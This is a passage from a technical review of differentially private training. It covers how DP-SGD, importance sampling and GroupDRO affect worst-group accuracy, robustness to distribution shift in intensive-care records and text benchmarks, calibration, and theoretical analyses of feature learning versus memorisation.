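3. The privacy calculation treats every example as if it had the highest of these probabilities, p*.

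The 1,000 photographs of cows and camels fall into four groups of 450, 50, 450 and 50, and the average sampling rate is 0.1. A cow on grass enters a batch with probability 0.056, and a cow on sand with probability 0.5. The average batch still holds 100 photographs, but now 25 come from each group.

However, the privacy loss per update increases. If one update on a fixed batch has a guarantee of ε, random sampling with probability p* reduces this to ln(1 − p* + p*·e^ε). At ε = 1, the result is 0.16 for p* = 0.1 and 0.62 for p* = 0.5, which is about four times as much. The developer has to compensate with more noise or fewer updates, which affects every group.

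The size of the smallest group therefore determines how far the highest sampling probability exceeds the average. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs with ten groups by gender and race, it is about 3 times the average. On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, it is 29 times the average. On the wildlife collection iNaturalist, where the smallest of 13 groups has 309 of the 550,000 training images, it is 137 times the average.

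### Results for groups and privacy budgets

Kulynych and colleagues first trained networks on CelebA with plain DP-SGD at several values of ε. The gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group shrank as ε fell, in line with the theory. They also published the accuracy on each group after 50 passes through the data without weight decay or early stopping. The last two columns of the table average the test accuracies on the four groups, weighted first by each group's share of the CelebA test set and then equally.

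| Training method | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | CelebA mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 42% | 96% | 80% |
| Loss weighting | 99% | 49% | 95% | 82% |
| Oversampling | 100% | 38% | 95% | 79% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% | 95% | 75% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 96% | 85% | 91% | 90% |

DP-SGD cut the train-test gap for blond men from 57 points to 12, but mainly because the network no longer fitted the blond men in the training set. Moving from the CelebA mix to an equal mix lowered its accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and left it less accurate than ordinary training after the shift. DP-IS-SGD lost only about one point and had by far the highest accuracy after the shift, though its accuracy on the original mix was 4 points lower. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so differences of a few points in their column mean little, but the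 rise from 29% to 85% is far too large to be chance. Kulynych and colleagues gave no ε for these runs.

They did give privacy budgets for a separate comparison of disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. On CelebA, at ε between 2 and 12, disparity was 40 to 60 points lower with DP-IS-SGD than with DP-SGD, while average accuracy was about 8 points lower. Most of the reduction in disparity comes from higher accuracy on the worst-off group. In the table above, disparity falls by 64 points, from 71 to 7. Higher accuracy on blond men accounts for 56 of those points, and lower accuracy on men with other hair colours accounts for the other 8.

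Results on the other datasets were less favourable. Kulynych and colleagues describe the UTKFace results as similar to those on CelebA, but elsewhere in the paper they explain that the two methods had similar disparity on UTKFace because its largest group is only about seven times the size of its smallest, so oversampling changes little. On iNaturalist, disparity fell but overall accuracy dropped badly. They attribute the drop to the very small minority group, because of which each update uses so much of the privacy budget.

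In a test on the census income data, DP-IS-SGD needed a noise multiplier of 5 to reach an ε of about 0.7, compared with 1 for DP-SGD. Disparity fell from 85 points to 25, and overall accuracy fell from 80.2% to 76.6%. Always predicting the lower income bracket would give about 75.5% accuracy, but a disparity of 100 points. The model, a logistic regression trained on tens of thousands of records, could memorise little, so the drop in disparity probably came from rebalancing the groups.

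### Worst-group accuracy on five datasets

Kulynych and colleagues also tested DP-IS-SGD as a method for robustness, without requiring privacy. They compared it with non-private methods that used either weight decay or Gaussian noise in the gradients. The noise gave no privacy guarantee because the gradients were not clipped. They used validation data to choose each method's regularisation strength and stopping point. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

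| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay | 73.0 | 86.3 | 41.8 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| Oversampling, weight decay | 82.4 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| Loss weighting, weight decay | 89.0 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| GroupDRO, weight decay | 84.5 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| DP-IS-SGD | 86.0 | 82.5 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
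| Oversampling, noise | 84.9 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Loss weighting, noise | 88.5 | 88.5 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| GroupDRO, noise | 83.3 | 87.5 | 56.4 | 71.3 | 78.0 |

DP-IS-SGD beat ordinary training on every dataset except UTKFace. Compared with oversampling and weight decay, it did better on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, slightly worse on UTKFace, and 19 points worse on iNaturalist.

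The label "DP" is misleading for several of these runs. The largest noise multiplier in the search was 0.01 on the two text datasets, which would give an ε in the thousands, and 0.0001 on iNaturalist. The theorem that links privacy to generalisation therefore gives no useful information about these results.

Privacy noise therefore also cannot explain the poor result on iNaturalist. Clipping is a more likely cause, since oversampling with noise and no clipping reached 71.0%. Kulynych and colleagues raised the clipping threshold to 10 because training did not converge with the threshold of 1 that they used elsewhere. Batch size may also have contributed, because the DP-IS-SGD batches averaged about 55 images and the others held 256.

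Small differences in the table are unreliable. The smallest iNaturalist group has 37 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by 2.7 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact ranking of the methods, and found differences of up to 5 points between validation and test accuracy.

They found a similar benefit from gradient noise in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way was about 30 percentage points more accurate on altered training images than on altered test images. Noise reduced the gap to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also raised accuracy on altered test images to about the level that early stopping achieves, but larger amounts lowered it.

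### Private training with GroupDRO

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, combined DP-SGD with GroupDRO instead of oversampling. The four tasks were recognising blond hair in CelebA, sorting blog posts by topic, judging whether customer reviews were positive, and predicting share-price volatility from recordings of company executives. British and American reviews were separate datasets, making five in total. The table shows the difference between the best and worst groups without privacy and at ε of about 1, measured by accuracy for CelebA, squared error for volatility, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the rest.

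| Dataset | ERM, no privacy | ERM, ε ≈ 1 | GroupDRO, no privacy | GroupDRO, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.556 | 0.770 | 0.514 | 0.056 |
| Blog posts | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Reviews, UK | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Reviews, US | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Volatility | 0.302 | 0.573 | 0.221 | 0.421 |

Private training widened performance differences between groups on all five datasets under ERM, but narrowed them on four under GroupDRO. Hansen and colleagues conclude that privacy can make group-robust training fairer.

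Only CelebA supports that conclusion strongly. Its average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.3%, and the averages and differences imply that accuracy on the worst group rose from below 49% to above 81%. The change for blog posts was 0.001, and for both sets of reviews it was within the variation between runs. On the American reviews, F1 also fell from 0.899 to 0.342. If F1 is averaged over both labels, that is close to the score of a classifier that gives every review the same label, which treats the groups equally only because it ignores what the reviews say. The review datasets also had groups of almost equal size in training, so GroupDRO had little imbalance to correct.

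On the volatility task, private training nearly doubled the difference between groups, even with GroupDRO. This was the only task without a pretrained network, and just 42 of its 375 training recordings were of women.

Strict privacy budgets remain difficult even for methods designed for them. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' method, ASC, samples more heavily from groups on which the model does worse and lowers the clipping threshold for those groups, which keeps the privacy loss from an update the same for all groups. On CelebA, where the model classified gender and the groups were defined by gender and hair colour, worst-group accuracy at ε = 1 was 16.7% with DP-SGD, 28.3% with loss weighting and 64.4% with ASC. Average accuracy across the groups also rose, from 67.8% with DP-SGD to 75.9% with ASC.

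On a bank-fraud dataset, ASC raised worst-group accuracy from 0.9% to 46.3%, which is still below chance for a yes-or-no question. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that privacy limits how much a very small group can contribute to any update, so no choice of sampling and clipping removes the problem completely. They did not test DP-IS-SGD. Their privacy guarantee protects an example's features and label but not its group membership.

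### Regularisation or reduced memorisation

The formal privacy guarantee does not explain the gains in robustness. Oversampling with gradient noise but no privacy guarantee beat DP-IS-SGD on three of the five datasets, and oversampling with weight decay did about as well as oversampling with noise on most datasets. Kulynych and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay or shorter training narrowed the train-test gap for the worst group on CelebA, just as a smaller ε did.

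Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had already achieved similar gains without any privacy mechanism. The table gives their training and test accuracies on the worst group in CelebA.

| Regularisation | ERM, training / test | GroupDRO, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% |

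The strong weight decay was 1,000 times the usual amount. Under ERM, both kinds of regularisation lowered accuracy on the worst group. A regularised network cannot fit all the training data, and under ERM it fails to fit the small groups first because they contribute least to the average loss. Under GroupDRO, the network has to keep the worst group's training accuracy high, and with regularisation most of that accuracy carries over to new photographs.

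Since a group's average memorisation score is roughly its train-test gap, Kulynych and colleagues' CelebA results imply average scores for blond men of about 0.62 with oversampling, 0.12 with DP-SGD and 0.11 with DP-IS-SGD. The two private methods reduced memorisation almost equally, but accuracy on new photographs of blond men was 29% with DP-SGD and 85% with DP-IS-SGD. Reducing memorisation is therefore not enough without rebalancing, and both are necessary in a network that fits all its training data.

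This comparison does not establish a cause, however. The cause may be the mechanism Bayat and colleagues propose, in which a network that cannot memorise blond men has to learn features that all blond people share, and oversampling adds to the pressure. But regularisation has other effects: weight decay shrinks all the parameters, and early stopping keeps the network close to its pretrained starting point, which already contains useful features. Either could improve accuracy on blond men directly, with lower memorisation scores as a by-product.

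The 2024 version of *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* attributes the CelebA result to regularisation, on the grounds that Gaussian noise is nearly equivalent to weight decay and early stopping. However, the Bishop theorem it cites concerns noise added to the inputs, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients. Regularisers are also not interchangeable in practice. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect of loss weights, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. Strong weight decay did not help Sagawa and colleagues' language model on MultiNLI, while early stopping combined with GroupDRO raised its worst-group accuracy to 77.7%. Differences in memorisation might explain these exceptions, but neither study measured the memorisation scores of individual examples.

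To isolate the effect of memorisation, a researcher would need to compare models that fit the training data equally well but have different memorisation scores. Oversampling and DP-IS-SGD come fairly close to this for blond men in CelebA, with training accuracies of 100% and 96%. But they fit the other groups differently, and DP-IS-SGD also changes the gradients and the batches.

Even with a perfect match, accuracy on new photographs of blond men from the same dataset would be the wrong outcome to measure, because when training accuracy is equal, a lower average score means higher test accuracy by definition. The outcome has to be measured on data that do not enter the score, such as photographs of blond men from another source or edited pictures in which only the hair colour changes.

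To run the experiment, a researcher could tune noise, weight decay and early stopping until each gives, say, 95% training accuracy in every group. For each regulariser, they could then vary memorisation separately, for example with Becker and colleagues' penalty, and estimate memorisation scores by training on random subsets of the data. If reduced memorisation causes the gains, models with the same scores should do equally well on the outside photographs whichever regulariser they used. If the regularisers help in some other way, their results should differ even when the scores match.

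## Private training when inputs, labels or the time period change

The privacy guarantee does not limit errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as those from new record-keeping software or a new camera, but private models could still be robust in practice. Two studies compared private and ordinary models under shifts that involve more than a change in the mix of groups, with conflicting results.

### Smaller gaps under covariate and label shift

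Hulkund, in *Improving Robustness to Distribution Shift with Methods from Differential Privacy* (2022), compared private training with empirical risk minimisation under covariate shift and label shift of varying severity. The private models had a smaller "generalization gap" under every type and severity of shift, but Hulkund reports better performance on the shifted data only for label shift. The study was a workshop poster, and its published abstract gives no datasets, ε values or accuracies, so the size of the effects can't be judged from it.

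It also doesn't define "generalization gap", and the choice of definition can change the comparison. Suppose an ordinary model is 100% accurate on its training data, 80% on fresh data from the same distribution and 70% after a shift, while a private model scores 76%, 75% and 65%. The drop from training accuracy to accuracy after the shift is 30 points for the ordinary model and 11 for the private one. The shift gap, which is measured from accuracy on fresh data, is 10 points for both. Private training narrows the train-test gap even without a shift, so a measure that includes that gap will usually be smaller for private models even if they are no more robust.

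The better performance under label shift is harder to explain, because private models tend to do worst on rare classes. One possibility is that the common classes became more common. For example, an ordinary model might be 90% accurate on both of two classes, while a private one is 97% accurate on the common class and 60% on the rare one. If the common class grows to 95% of the test data, the private model's overall accuracy is about 95%, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. If the classes become equally frequent, the private model's accuracy is only 78.5%, while the ordinary model's is still 90%.

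Hulkund also lists *The Limits of Algorithmic Stability for Robustness to Distribution Shift*, a paper from the same workshop, with the more cautious summary that stability alone does not guarantee robustness. Hulkund's co-authors on the paper included Vinith Suriyakumar and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had worked on the study that found no general benefit from privacy.

### Intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012

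That earlier study, by Suriyakumar and colleagues, used MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. The team kept 21,877 stays, each the patient's first and at least 36 hours long. The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death in intensive care, a stay of more than three days, and the start of treatment with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

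For each task, the team trained a logistic regression and a neural network. The network was a GRU-D, which is designed for irregular time series, on the first two tasks and a convolutional network on the third. They trained each model at three privacy levels:

- "None" was ordinary training.
- "Low" used DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of 5 and a noise multiplier of 0.1. This gave an ε between about 159,000 and 60 million, which is no privacy guarantee in any practical sense.
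- "High" used a threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, for an ε between 0.66 and 3.54.

To measure robustness from 2006 to 2007, for example, they trained a model on 2006 records, tested it on records from both years and took the difference between the two results. Most year-to-year changes were small, but the hospital switched record software between 2008 and 2009.

The table gives each model's AUROC, the same ranking measure as AUC, averaged over the shifted test years. Guessing scores 0.5.

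| Task and model | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mortality, GRU-D | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Length of stay, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Length of stay, GRU-D | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Vasopressors, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Vasopressors, convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Since these are scores on shifted data, they settle how good performance was after the shift: ordinary training did best in all six cases.

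Small training sets are probably part of the reason. The data for 2006 contain 1,931 stays, of which only about 140 ended in death. The noise was also large relative to the signal in each batch. The logistic regression had roughly 1,650 weights, one for each of 69 inputs in each of 24 hours. With batches of 64 patients, the high setting adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/64 to each weight's average gradient. Over all the weights, the noise vector has a length of √1,650 / 64, or about 0.63. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1 and is usually much shorter, because different patients' gradients partly cancel.

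Performance fell after the software change at every privacy level. On the vasopressor task, the private convolutional network's performance fell much more than the ordinary network's. The exception was mortality, where the high-privacy models were steadier than the ordinary ones between 2007 and 2009.

### How severe each shift was

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested whether the gap grew with the severity of the shift. They measured severity as follows:

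1. Train a classifier to tell whether a record comes from the training year or the test year. If it does better than chance, the two years differ.
2. Take the 100 records that this classifier most confidently assigns to the test year.
3. Measure how accurately a non-private model from the training year predicts the outcome for those 100 patients. Low accuracy means a severe shift.

When predicting mortality, the logistic regression was 93% accurate on these records in 2007, 72% in 2008 and 14% in 2009. The GRU-D scored 90%, 74% and 86% in the same years, and its worst year was 2006, at 13%. So the same hospital data can be a severe shift for one model and a mild one for another. On the other two tasks, accuracy hardly changed when the hospital switched software. The team had merged measurements that the two record systems stored under different codes, which probably removed much of the shift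 before training.

They then calculated the correlation between severity and the gap in AUROC. A positive correlation means that the gap grew as the shift became more severe.

| Task and model | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Mortality, GRU-D | 0.23 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Length of stay, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Length of stay, GRU-D | −0.57 | −0.51 | 0.17 |
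| Vasopressors, logistic regression | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Vasopressors, convolutional network | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that none of the correlations is significant, so these data do not show that privacy improves robustness. But by their own p-values, two correlations for the convolutional network are significant, at 0.00 for ordinary training and 0.03 for high privacy. Their conclusion about robustness still holds, because both correlations are positive. With 18 correlations in the table, a single p-value of 0.03 is also about what chance would produce.

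The test had little statistical power in any case, because it used only eleven test years. A correlation had to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be significant. Even the fall from 0.60 to −0.03 for mortality could plausibly be chance.

A correlation also doesn't measure how large the gaps are. If three increasingly severe shifts produce gaps of 4, 8 and 12 points in an ordinary model and 1, 2 and 3 points in a private model, both correlations could be equally high, although the private model's gaps are a quarter of the size. Hulkund's finding of smaller gaps and this finding of no clear change in the correlation could therefore both be true of the same models.

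### A model near chance has little left to lose

The mortality exception is weak evidence of robustness because of a floor effect. Averaged over the shifted years, the GRU-D's AUROC was 0.79 without privacy and 0.53 at high privacy, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. If a new shift halved each model's advantage over guessing, the non-private model would fall 14.5 points to 0.645, while the private one would fall only 1.5 points to 0.515. Even a shift that reduced the private model to guessing would lower its AUROC by only 3 points, which is no more than the study's margin of error for that score.

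The team's chest X-ray classifier is an extreme case. Its average AUROC was 0.84 when trained without privacy and 0.49 at high privacy. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, so the private classifier had no accuracy to lose when used on data from other hospitals.

The private logistic regression for mortality may have been almost as uninformative when it had to give a yes-or-no answer. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared white and Black patients on how often the model predicted death, how many deaths it caught and how many survivors it identified. At high privacy, all three differences were 0.000 with a variation of 0.000. A model that predicted survival for everyone would produce the same result. It would be correct about 93% of the time in most years, and its accuracy would change only with the death rate.

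The exception also occurred on the task where privacy had reduced performance the most, as a floor effect would predict. A floor effect fits less well with the results from objective perturbation, a private method that adds a random term to the loss instead of noise to the gradients. When the team repeated the logistic regressions with this method at the same ε of 3.54, the average AUROC for mortality was only 0.54, yet the extra stability did not appear. The privacy budget alone therefore does not explain why the DP-SGD models were more stable.

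Suriyakumar and colleagues offer another explanation, closer to the argument that memorisation does harm. They estimated how much each training patient helped or hurt the logistic regression's predictions for each test patient. When the model was trained without privacy, these influences varied little in 2007. In 2009, after the software change, they varied widely and many training patients hurt predictions. Training with high privacy kept the influences small in both years.

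But clipping and noise also removed the benefit of rare cases. Without privacy, patients who had died were the most helpful group for predicting mortality, with an average influence of 2.28. At high privacy, this fell to 0.04. The team acknowledge that they cannot separate the extra stability from the loss of performance, and that the loss was too large for firm conclusions about robustness.

### Small gaps in calibration at a poor level

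A private model can have a small gap and still perform poorly, even when its accuracy is well above chance. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

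The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with DP-SGD at ε = 8. One task was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The loss and calibration error differed less between training and test data than in ordinary training, but both were high. On test data, the private model had an accuracy of 85.0% and a calibration error of 14.9 points, compared with 91.4% and 2.8 points for the ordinary model.

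The private model's calibration error is almost exactly equal to its error rate of 15.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that private models were close to fully confident on nearly every example, and a fully confident model's calibration error equals its error rate. Such a model is as overconfident on its training data as on fresh data, so the gap between its calibration errors on the two is small.

They traced the overconfidence mainly to clipping. On MultiNLI, an entailment task, training with noise but no clipping gave high accuracy and low calibration error. Early stopping and moderate weight decay improved calibration, but DP-SGD made it worse, so the effect of private training here is not just regularisation.

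Most of this calibration error was easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides a model's outputs by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. Platt scaling is a slightly more flexible version. Zhang and colleagues held back 10% of the training data and used it to learn the correction privately. On QNLI, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error to 3.1 points, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Neither method would recover the AUROC lost in the hospital study, where the mortality model ranked patients almost at random.

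### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on text datasets from other sources. They were still focused on calibration, but subtracting the accuracy on each new dataset from the accuracy on the original task gives the shift gap. In QQP, the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and in MRPC, whether two news sentences do. The other test sets are about whether one sentence follows from another.

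| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary, accuracy | Private, accuracy | Ordinary, gap | Private, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | HANS | 66.8% | 52.0% | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| MultiNLI | SciTail | 78.5% | 77.6% | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| MultiNLI | RTE | 79.1% | 74.4% | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| MultiNLI | WNLI | 50.7% | 45.1% | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| QNLI | HANS | 53.8% | 50.5% | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| QNLI | SciTail | 74.5% | 72.9% | 16.9 | 12.1 |
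| QNLI | RTE | 52.0% | 56.6% | 39.4 | 28.5 |
| QNLI | WNLI | 54.9% | 47.2% | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| QQP | MRPC | 72.6% | 74.8% | 17.9 | 12.1 |

The private model had the smaller gap in five of the nine tests but the higher accuracy after the shift in only two. Private models therefore do not always have smaller gaps, and a smaller gap often comes with worse performance. The gaps are rough, partly because the tasks change along with the text. For instance, MultiNLI has three possible labels, while its four test sets have two. This affects both methods, so the comparison between them is still fair.

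The private QNLI model's gap on HANS was 3 points smaller than the ordinary model's, but this is a floor effect in practice, because the private model scored within half a point of the 50% expected from guessing. It kept about 1% of its original advantage over guessing, while the ordinary model kept about 9%.

The MultiNLI models' result on HANS is the most worrying for private training. HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". The private model was less than 4 points behind the ordinary one on MultiNLI itself, but almost 15 points behind on HANS, where it was barely better than guessing. So the private model seems to have relied more on shortcuts, whereas one would expect it to rely on them less if limiting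 memorisation pushed a model towards core features.

The private models' two wins were smaller. They led by 2.2 points on MRPC and by 4.6 points on RTE, but on RTE neither QNLI model was much better than guessing.

### Why the two tests disagree

Hulkund and the hospital study by Suriyakumar and colleagues probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Hulkund compared the sizes of gaps, whereas the hospital study's formal test compared how closely gaps followed severity. If Hulkund's gaps are measured from training accuracy, they also include the train-test gap, which the hospital study left out.

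The shifts also differed, because Hulkund studied covariate shift and label shift separately, while a new year in a hospital can simultaneously change the patients, the death rate, the treatments and how staff record them. The theory covers pure label shift, at least for a small enough ε, but not a measurement whose meaning changes when the software changes.

The floor effect may have produced Hulkund's small gaps if the private models were inaccurate to begin with, but it cannot explain why they performed better under label shift. It may also have produced the hospital study's only result in favour of privacy.

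A fairer comparison would start from models that perform equally well before the shift. The model with the smaller gap would then be the better one after the shift, and the floor effect would no longer favour either. Zhang and colleagues compared calibration this way, stopping ordinary training early, once accuracy was within 1% of the private model's. The ordinary models were still better calibrated.

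The reported figures allow only a rough comparison of accuracy under shift, from MultiNLI to SciTail. An ordinary model stopped after two passes through the data scored 84.2% on MultiNLI and 78.1% on SciTail, and the private model scored 82.8% and 77.6%. An ordinary model with strong dropout scored 83.8% on MultiNLI but only 74.2% on SciTail. On this one shift, private training was about as robust as early stopping and more robust than dropout.

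Comparisons of this kind appear scarce on standard benchmarks, such as the WILDS datasets in which images come from new hospitals or cameras. Among recent work, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* instead deals with adversarial changes to inputs. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) combine privacy with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible distributions. They say this combination has received much less attention than private empirical risk minimisation.

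## How clipping and noise change which features a network learns

Tests on finished models measure accuracy, but they don't show how private training changes what a network learns. Four recent mathematical analyses track how strongly a small network responds, at each training step, to the core feature and to the details of individual examples. One finds that the noise added for privacy can help the network learn the core feature, while the other three mostly find harm.

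### A feature patch and a noise patch

All four analyses use nearly the same imaginary data. Each input has two parts, called patches. The feature patch contains the core feature, a fixed pattern that depends on the label, such as the shape of a cow or a camel. The noise patch contains the example-specific features, a list of random numbers that differs from one example to the next, like the stones and fence posts in a particular photograph.

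Each filter in the network's first layer is a list of weights. The filter multiplies its weights by the values in a patch and adds up the results to give a response. An activation function transforms the responses, and a fixed second layer averages them for each class. A filter can learn to respond to the core feature, which helps on new examples, or to the noise patches of particular training examples, which usually doesn't. Many training examples push the filters towards the core feature, but only one example pushes them towards any given noise patch.

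None of the analyses includes a spurious feature, and in each one the training and test examples come from the same distribution. The analyses are therefore only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

### When privacy noise helps the network learn a weak feature

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with a private version that adds Gaussian noise at every step. The private version doesn't clip gradients, so its privacy guarantee depends on the gradients staying small on the paper's hypothetical data.

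The result depends on the activation function, which is nearly flat for small positive responses and has a slope of 1 above a threshold κ. Below the threshold, the slope at a positive response z is (z/κ)^(q−1), where q is at least 3. If q = 3 and the response is a tenth of κ, the slope is 0.01, so the filter learns at a hundredth of the speed it would above the threshold.

All responses start out small. Let r be the length of a noise patch divided by the length of the core feature. When r is large, noise patches have larger responses and steeper slopes, but the core feature has the advantage of appearing in all n examples. In ordinary training, memorisation dominates when r is above about n^(1/q), ignoring constants and logarithms. The network then fits every training example through its noise patch, and the response to the core feature stays close to its starting level. Shi and colleagues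 prove that the test error is then at least 11%.

Privacy noise moves the weights at random. After enough steps, some filter's response to the core feature passes κ by chance, and the filter then learns at full speed. Responses to the noise patches can pass κ in the same way. But once all the slopes are 1, the response to the core feature grows about n/r² times as fast as the response to any one noise patch, so it dominates if r is well below √n. Private training therefore has the advantage roughly when

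n^(1/q) < r < √n

With a million examples and q = 3, this range is 100 to 1,000. The theorem also requires r to be small compared with √d/m², where d is the number of values in a patch and m is the number of filters per class. Under these conditions, private training has a test error of at most 1% with high probability.

This guarantee depends on early stopping. Privacy noise builds up in the weights and would eventually outweigh the core feature on new examples, even though the training loss can keep falling. Each extra step also uses up privacy budget. Early stopping would not help ordinary training in this setting, because its test loss stays above 0.1 from the first step.

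Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 simulated training examples.

| Noise patch length ÷ core feature length | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

These settings fall outside the theorem's strict conditions, but the advantage appears about where the rough formula predicts, between 10 and 32 for q = 3. But the privacy is weak. Shi and colleagues' formula gives the last row an ε of about 42 after 100 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

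The noise helps move the network's response to the core feature out of the flat part of the activation function, which then reduces the need for memorisation. It doesn't work by blocking memorisation. An ordinary ReLU, the most common activation function, has no such flat part for positive responses because its slope there is always 1. Larger starting weights might have the same benefit as the noise, but they wouldn't provide any privacy.

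Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, also without clipping. Their activation function gets steeper as its input grows, so whichever response is larger early in training tends to stay larger. Their conditions also keep the accumulated privacy noise no larger than the random starting weights, which is too small to change the order. If ordinary training memorises the noise patches in this setting, private training does too at any practical ε, and more data does not help.

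Ding and colleagues also conclude that private training needs a stronger core feature. In simulations where the core feature was 0.6 times as long as the noise patch, private training at ε = 1 or 5 closely followed ordinary training. At ε = 0.2, the network memorised noise about as strongly as it learned the core feature, and this stopped only when the core feature was three times as long as the noise patch. The theorem supports this conclusion less strongly, because for large n its extra condition for private training follows from the condition for ordinary training whenever ε is at least 1/√n, which the paper assumes.

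### Why rare groups with weak features lose the most

Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen, in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, include clipping and use ordinary ReLUs. Each class in their data has a common feature and a rare one, as if most cows were brown and a few were white. For each group, they prove an upper bound on the test loss. Apart from constants, it is

(starting loss) × (a factor that shrinks during training) + 1 / (√n · γ · Λ) + m / (Λ · γ · F)

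It depends on three properties of the group:

- γ is the group's share of the training data.
- F, the feature-to-noise ratio, is the length of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The noise patches do not enter into it.
- Λ, the clipping factor, is the clipping threshold C divided by the sum of the feature's length and the typical length of a noise patch. A small Λ means that clipping can shorten the group's gradients a lot.

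The term with √n is the error from limited data, and the term with F is the error that privacy adds. The table gives both terms for two groups from Xu and Chen's simulation, in which noise patches have a typical length of 2. The values of C (1) and the standard deviation of the privacy noise (0.1) are illustrative.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data, γ | 0.44 | 0.11 |
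| Feature length | 4 | 0.5 |
| Feature-to-noise ratio, F | 40 | 5 |
| Clipping factor, Λ | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Privacy term, 1 / (Λ · γ · F) | 0.34 | 4.55 |

The privacy term is 13 times as large for the rare group as for the common one. The rare group's lower frequency accounts for a factor of 4 and its weaker feature for a factor of 8, while lighter clipping offsets part of the difference. The limited-data term is only 1.7 times as large. The rare group makes up a fifth of the two groups' training data. If it makes up half of their test data, the average privacy term roughly doubles, from 1.2 to 2.4.

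These are upper bounds, so the actual losses may differ by less. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, and its privacy term likewise grows as the feature gets weaker or the group gets rarer.

In their simulation, more privacy noise raised the test loss and widened the differences between groups. They also trained private networks on MNIST at ε = 3, varying the number of 5s in the training set. Accuracy on 5s was 97% with 3,000 training examples and 71% with 100. To weaken the features, they shrank the object in each image by adding a border. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. They don't list networks trained without privacy for comparison, and those would probably also do worse with fewer examples or smaller objects, so the share of each drop due to privacy is unknown.

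### When the noise patch contains useful information

The three analyses above assume that nothing a network learns from one example's noise patch helps with another. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that noise patches are random but share some structure within a class. This is a version of Feldman's coupling, in which memorising one white camel helps with the next.

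A network can then classify a new example correctly by recognising either the core feature or a pattern in the noise patch that it picked up by memorising similar examples. Clipping interferes with memorisation by shortening each step towards a memorised pattern, and privacy noise interferes by disturbing the result.

The core feature lies along a single direction, so only the privacy noise in that direction affects it. The class patterns are spread over many directions and pick up noise from all of them. The bound on the error for atypical examples therefore multiplies the privacy noise by roughly √d, where d is the number of values in a patch, or by about 32 when d is 1,000. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that private training harms atypical examples the most, but their proof compares two upper bounds, which does not show that the error itself is larger.

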